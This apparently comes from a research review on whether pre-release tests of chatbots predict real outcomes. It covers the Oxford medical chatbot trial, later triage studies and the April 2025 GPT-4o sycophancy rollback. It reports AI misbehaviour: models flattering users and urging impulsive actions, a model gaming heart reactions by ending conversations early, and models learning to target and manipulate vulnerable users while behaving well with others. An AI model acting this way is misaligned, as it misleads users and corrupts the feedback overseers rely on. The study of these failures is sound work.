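Developers often test medical chatbots with exam questions or simulated patients before releasing them. The Oxford trial provides evidence about the predictive validity of such tests because it compares their results with the decisions of real users. Bean and colleagues ran the tests after the trial, but a developer could have run them before anyone used these chatbots.

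This trial is the strongest check of a proxy among the cases here. Clinicians who rate a transcript can judge the advice, but they have to guess what the user will do with it. The trial recorded what people chose, compared their choices with answers doctors had set beforehand, and used a randomly assigned control group to show how people would have managed without the chatbot. The study of food photographs also measured decisions, but it used a simulated AI and was not about medicine.

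For the exam test, the researchers took 236 questions that mentioned conditions relevant to the ten scenarios from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. The chatbots usually scored above 60%, the approximate pass mark for people. They scored higher on these questions than their users did on the scenarios in all 30 combinations of chatbot and scenario for naming conditions, and in 26 of 30 for choosing care. In several cases, a chatbot scored over 80% on the exam questions while fewer than 20% of its users got the scenario right.

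Bean and colleagues found that exam scores were largely uncorrelated with users' results. This may be partly because some exam scores were imprecise. Only six questions covered tinnitus, so one question could change that score by 17 percentage points. Still, a developer could not have used these scores to predict which medical problems would give users the most trouble.

Bean and colleagues used GPT-4o to simulate the patients, instructing it to behave like a person without medical knowledge. The simulated patients consulted the three chatbots about the same scenarios in 300 conversations. They chose the right level of care 57.3% of the time and named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time, much better than real people on both measures.

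The simulated patients also varied far less than real people. In 26 of the 30 combinations, either all ten simulated patients made the right choice about care or all ten made the wrong one. Real people given the same scenario leave out different symptoms and trust the chatbot to different degrees.

Even if the simulated patients' scores were too high overall, they could still have shown which scenarios people would find hard. The researchers tested this with a regression, whose slope estimates how much the real score changes when the simulated score changes. A slope of 1 means both rise by the same amount, and a slope of 0 means the simulated score gives no indication of the real one.

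| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope for level of care | 0.33 ± 0.25 | 0.31 ± 0.31 | 0.20 ± 0.38 |
| Slope for relevant conditions | −0.01 ± 0.34 | −0.17 ± 0.29 | −0.01 ± 0.51 |

For naming conditions, the simulated and real scores show no sign of a relationship. The results for level of care are harder to interpret, because a low slope need not mean a weak relationship when nearly all the simulated scores are 0% or 100%. If 60% of real people chose correctly in every scenario that the simulated patients always got right, and 27% did in every scenario that they always got wrong, the slope would be only 0.33, even though the simulation had separated the easier scenarios from the harder ones perfectly. Ten scenarios per chatbot are too few to tell whether the simulated patients were a rough guide to which decisions people would find difficult or no guide at all.

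The trial also compared only three chatbots, too few to show whether exams or simulations can identify the best one. It simulated patients in only one way, using one model and a short set of instructions. The simulated users in VERA-MH and SIM-VAIL have more detailed profiles and might behave more realistically, but their developers have not compared them with real users in this way.

### What the trial leaves open

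The participants read about symptoms instead of experiencing them, earned £2.25 and faced no consequences for choosing badly. Real patients might do better because they can feel where it hurts and can answer questions that a written scenario doesn't cover, but they might also be too frightened or unwell to describe their symptoms clearly. All ten conditions were fairly common, and the results could differ for rare ones, which are harder to look up.

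AI summaries were not yet common in search results in 2024, so the trial mostly compared chatbots with ordinary web pages. Researchers repeating it now would have to decide whether to let the control group read AI-written answers.

Most importantly, the chatbots date from 2024, and much stronger models have replaced them. Bean and colleagues expected newer models to do better on medical benchmarks, but were unsure whether users would benefit. By December 2026, nobody appeared to have repeated the trial with newer models. Other research does little to fill the gap. According to the review *Mapping applications and evaluations of LLM-enabled AI chatbots for health purposes*, studies of how people respond to chatbots' advice have mostly measured what people intend to do, not what they do.

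Newer systems may still misjudge urgency. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports 960 responses from ChatGPT Health, which OpenAI launched in January 2026, to 60 written cases, each presented in 16 ways. The system recommended care that was not urgent enough in 52% of emergencies, including some cases of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

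Advisory Board (2026) reports that OpenAI objected that the test did not reflect typical use, because people are supposed to ask follow-up questions and give more context. This is a reasonable criticism of a test without users, but the Oxford participants could do both and still did worse than the chatbots alone. Advisory Board also quotes John Mafi, a doctor at UCLA Health, who wants companies to show in a controlled trial that such tools do more good than harm before releasing them.

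Studies with real patients are more encouraging. Google tested a chatbot that takes patients' medical histories before they see a doctor, the skill the Oxford chatbots seemed to lack. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one on safety grounds, though they corrected or added to up to six conversations. With 98 patients, the true rate of such stops could still be about 3%. The chatbot's suggested diagnoses included the confirmed one in more than half of cases, according to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*.

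However, Google's parent company paid for the study, which took place at one hospital and had no comparison group. The patients also already had appointments, so they did not have to decide whether to seek care.

*Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment* (Xi, 2026) summarises research by Cotte and colleagues that did examine that decision, in patients who used an AI symptom checker. The patients became less uncertain and made more appropriate use of health services. Symptom checkers usually lead users through a series of questions, which may prevent some of the omissions seen in the Oxford transcripts. But a change after using a tool is weaker evidence than a difference from a randomised control group, because people's symptoms and plans also change on their own.

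A large Chinese trial comes closest to repeating the Oxford one. Participants first guessed what was wrong without help, then used either the chatbot DeepSeek or a search engine, according to Veeva's trial listing, *The diagnostic and triage capacity of laypeople large language model collaboration*. The researchers also planned to compare participants' answers with those of doctors and of DeepSeek alone. A second listing, Huazhong University of Science and Technology's *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China*, gives 6,360 participants and a completion date of July 2025. The researchers do not appear to have published the results yet.

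## User approval as a release signal: the GPT-4o update of April 2025

In the Oxford trial, people's approval of chatbots was a poor guide to how well they had performed when using them. Developers use similar signs of approval to train chatbots and decide whether to release them. In April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that users had liked in tests, then withdrew it within days because it was sycophantic.

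Sycophancy is the tendency of a language model to agree with, flatter or validate its users too much. It can concern the users themselves or facts, as when a chatbot abandons a correct answer because the user objects. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee et al., 2026) gives the example of someone who writes "I think I did something wrong" and gets the reply "You did what's right for you". This reply contradicts the user but flatters them, so a test that only counted agreement with users' statements would miss it.

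### The update and the checks it passed

OpenAI published two accounts of the incident. *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* appeared on 29 April, when ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users. In it, OpenAI blamed the incident on too much attention to short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) followed on 2 May with more detail about training and testing.

In this stage of training, the model writes replies, OpenAI scores them on a mixture of reward signals, such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. The update also included changes to memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been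 holding sycophancy in check. Neither account describes an experiment that removed only the thumbs signal, so it is unclear how much of the problem that signal caused.

Before the release, OpenAI ran automatic tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. Its safety tests mostly covered misuse by malicious users and questions on subjects such as suicide and health. It then gave the new version to a small number of users in an A/B test and compared their ratings, preferences and usage with those for the old version. These users seemed to like the update.

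The warning came from expert testers, who talk to each new model and judge how it feels to use. Some thought the update felt slightly off, but they did not identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style. OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o, but the company had no release test for it. OpenAI therefore had to weigh good metrics against the testers' vague unease. It released the update because users had responded well, and later called that decision "the wrong call".

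The A/B test was a weaker check than it appeared because thumbs ratings were part of both the reward and the test, much as ProKnow used one word list to choose questions and to grade them. If training had taught the model to win approval by flattery, the flattery would have counted as a success in the test.

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday, OpenAI had concluded from early usage and feedback that something was wrong. The model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

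### How approval stops tracking quality

OpenAI points out that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, so at first a reward based on ratings can teach a model useful things. But praising the user can raise the rating of almost any reply, while correcting a mistake takes an ability the model may not have. Once training has made the easy improvements in quality, the model can raise its score more easily by flattering users than by improving its replies further.

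A simple model shows what this does to the signal. Suppose a reply's approval is the sum of its quality and its flattery, and that the two vary independently. Then:

correlation of approval with quality = Q / √(Q² + F²)

Here Q and F are the standard deviations of quality and flattery among the rated replies. If the replies vary twice as much in quality as in flattery, the correlation is about 0.89, and approval is a good proxy for quality. If, after training, the replies vary four times as much in flattery as in quality, the correlation falls to about 0.24, even though users rate replies the same way as before. If flattery also displaces necessary criticism, the correlation can become negative.

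This is an example of Goodhart's law. Even if user approval tracked quality in every earlier version, it may stop doing so in the next one once developers optimize for it.

Meta ran an experiment that shows the process in a real chatbot. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a model to predict which replies from Meta's assistant would receive a "Love" reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. Across ten earlier versions of the assistant, none trained directly to earn hearts, the model's predictions had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in hearts that users gave. The researchers then used the predictions as a reward, alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety, and tested three versions on live users.

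| Weight on hearts | Hearts from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Baseline | Baseline | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often add a heart to the last message of a pleasant conversation, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely to get one. As a result, the most heavily trained version ended conversations too early, and in one example answered gibberish with repeated farewells. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions. That could be dangerous in a medical conversation, since the Oxford participants often left out symptoms that a question might have brought up.

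The predictions of hearts remained fairly accurate, but the link between hearts and helpfulness broke down, although Han and colleagues had generally found the two to be positively correlated. Helpfulness may have fallen partly because a model trained for three goals makes less progress on each. The helpfulness score is also a proxy, as it comes from a model trained on annotators' preferences. Hearts are rare, and the 28% rise amounts to 28 extra hearts in 100,000 replies, so the reward came from a tiny and probably unusual share of conversations.

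Average ratings can also hide harm that training does to a small group of users. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on feedback from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were vulnerable to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving properly with everyone else. Vulnerable people may be harder to identify among real users, but if a model learned to target them, an A/B test would show normal ratings from most people and high ratings from those it had manipulated.

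### Whether ratings track users' interests

Cheng and colleagues tested whether people approve of replies that are bad for them. In two experiments, participants imagined being a person whom a Reddit community had judged to be in the wrong in a dispute, then read a reply that sided with either that person or the community. In a third experiment, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The table shows how much sycophancy changed participants' answers, in points on seven-point scales.

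| | Scenarios (804 people) | Scenarios, source varied (801) | Live chat (800) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief that they were right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Rated quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

When participants wrote to the other person in the dispute, 75% of those who had read a critical reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read a sycophantic one. In the second experiment, the researchers told some participants that a human had written the reply. People rated the supposed human more highly, but sycophancy affected their judgement just as much when they thought the reply came from an AI.

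These results are strong for the scenarios, where a community had at least judged the person to be in the wrong. The live chats are harder to interpret because nobody established who was at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. The alternative to flattery was also harsh. According to the preprint of the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), the critical chatbot was told to treat the user's actions as "unreasonable, unjustified, and morally unacceptable", so the difference in ratings could partly reflect dislike of being condemned.

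Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, included the neutral chatbot that this comparison lacked. They assigned 1,364 people to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, and those with a chatbot discussed personal problems with it 12 times over three weeks. Compared with people who used the neutral chatbot, those who used the sycophantic one found it more helpful and felt better understood by it, but were slightly less satisfied with their real social lives (5.51 against 5.70 on a seven-point scale). The harm was small, since they did not spend less time with other people and their general well-being was no different, but it was in the opposite direction from their ratings of the chatbot.

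In another of their experiments, 500 people tried all three kinds of chatbot, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to choose it because it understood them best or was easiest to talk to, but they were no more likely than the others to say that their choice had given the most useful advice. This suggests that a single rating mixes at least two qualities, pleasantness and usefulness, and that the first can outweigh the second.

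Ratings from everyday use show a similar pattern, with one exception. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used a language model to classify more than 500,000 conversations that users of Anthropic's Claude had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Thumbs-ups were more common than average in conversations that could distort the user's beliefs or take over their personal decisions, and in those where users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. But they were much less common than average when users had acted on the chatbot's words and showed signs of having been harmed, for instance by sending a message it had written and then regretting it.

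Users can evidently give low ratings when they notice a harm, though this exception is partly built in, because regret was one of the signs used by the classifier. Someone who has come to believe a conspiracy theory has no reason to give a thumbs-down. The people who rate conversations may also differ from other users, and the study could not show how they would have rated a better reply.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* gives the best evidence that users' ratings need not conflict with their interests. Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had about 1,500 people state which way they were leaning and then make decisions drawn from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to give to a stranger. The ordinary chatbot was sycophantic, in that 62% of the points it raised favoured the user's leaning. Even so, it moved people with opposite leanings 0.22 standard deviations closer together and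 made answers more accurate on questions with a right answer. A version instructed to be more supportive had a weaker effect of this kind, and people rated it less useful and less enjoyable.

So approval doesn't rise without limit as a chatbot becomes more flattering. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found the same plateau when 200 people discussed policy questions with one of four versions of GPT-5.4-mini. The two sycophantic versions got no better ratings than the default. But people were less satisfied with the version told to put accuracy first (3.76 out of 5, against 4.41 for the default) and found it less respectful. In separate tests, that version kept to correct answers under pressure far more often than the others. The instructions may have changed its warmth as well as its honesty, so the study can't show which change people disliked.

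These findings probably differ because the tasks differ. In a four-minute chat about an investment, users may know that they lack information and value a chatbot that supplies it. Users who ask about a quarrel with a friend already have a view of what happened and may not realise that the chatbot has left out the friend's side. Many of the conversations in which safety matters most are more like the one about the quarrel.

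### The case for listening to users

Experts' judgements have weaknesses too. Han and colleagues argue that paid annotators follow guidelines written by researchers and may not share ordinary users' priorities. A clinician can check whether advice is correct, but the user knows whether it answered the question. Experts' criteria can also leave out what users need, as the discussion of HealthBench and MentalHealthBench showed. User feedback had helped to mislead OpenAI before the release, but it was also among the signals that led the company to withdraw the update.

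The testers' warning is more convincing in hindsight than it could have been at the time. OpenAI describes their work as partly judgement and taste, and neither account gives the number of testers, how many were uneasy, or how often they had felt the same about updates that turned out well. If they had also found half of the harmless updates slightly off, their unease would have been a poor reason to stop this one. Other researchers also cannot reproduce the testers' impressions the way they can rerun a benchmark.

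OpenAI could make this evidence easier to check without replacing it with a score. Testers could compare the old and new versions without knowing which is which, record their concerns before seeing the A/B results, and predict what users will complain about. After several releases, the company would know how much weight to give the testers' warnings.

### New release checks and sycophancy scores

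After the incident, OpenAI committed to treating behavioural problems, including deception and personality, as reasons to block a release even when A/B results look good. It began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to give more weight to hands-on testing. It also planned, in some cases, to let volunteers try a model early and give direct feedback. These changes are sensible because they let other evidence outweigh user approval. The accounts were written too early to show whether the changes worked.

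In its first account, OpenAI also promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction and to let users choose among several personalities. Choice alone is unlikely to solve the problem, since most people in Ibrahim and colleagues' study chose the sycophantic chatbot when they could compare it with others. Somewhat reassuringly, Conlon and Schwardmann found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time when they sent the same 60 opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies.

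A release test for sycophancy is another proxy, and it needs validating like the rest. One difficulty is that sycophancy takes several forms. *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) describes benchmarks that measure different ones. ELEPHANT looks for excessive validation of the user's self-image, SYCON Bench measures how quickly a model gives way under pressure, and SycoDrift takes account of whether the user's claim deserved agreement. Naveed and Fain show how far such measures can diverge:

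| Version of GPT-5.4-mini | Validates the user | Accepts the user's framing | Correct after repeated pressure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Told to put accuracy first | 50.1% | 20.3% | 81.9% |
| Default | 78.4% | 50.5% | 59.6% |
| Mildly sycophantic | 94.3% | 58.8% | 44.7% |
| Strongly sycophantic | 94.3% | 71.6% | 8.7% |

The last two versions validate users equally often, but one is about five times as likely as the other to end up with the right answer. A developer who tested only for validation would treat them as the same.

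There is less evidence on whether these scores predict what happens to users. The most direct comes from Conlon and Schwardmann, who found that people's decisions converged less on tasks where the chatbot's first reply was more one-sided. Naveed and Fain found that their four versions did not differ significantly in how often people changed their opinions, or in the quality of emails that another 198 people revised with their help. But these tasks were short and easy, and a language model graded the emails. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) presents a scale validated with psychometric methods. Such methods can show that a scale measures sycophancy consistently, but a developer also needs to know whether users of high-scoring chatbots fare worse. The three-week trial measured how users fared, but it compared versions of one model that the researchers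 had made deliberately different, and did not test whether a benchmark score could predict the effects of ordinary releases.

Scores for validation may also penalise good listening. In *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026), researchers rewrote people's replies to begin by showing that the writer had listened to the other person. An automatic measure of sycophancy labelled almost every rewritten reply as validating or more positive. A therapist who acknowledges a patient's fear before questioning a delusion might get the same label. If developers trained a chatbot to lower this score, it could become colder without becoming more honest.
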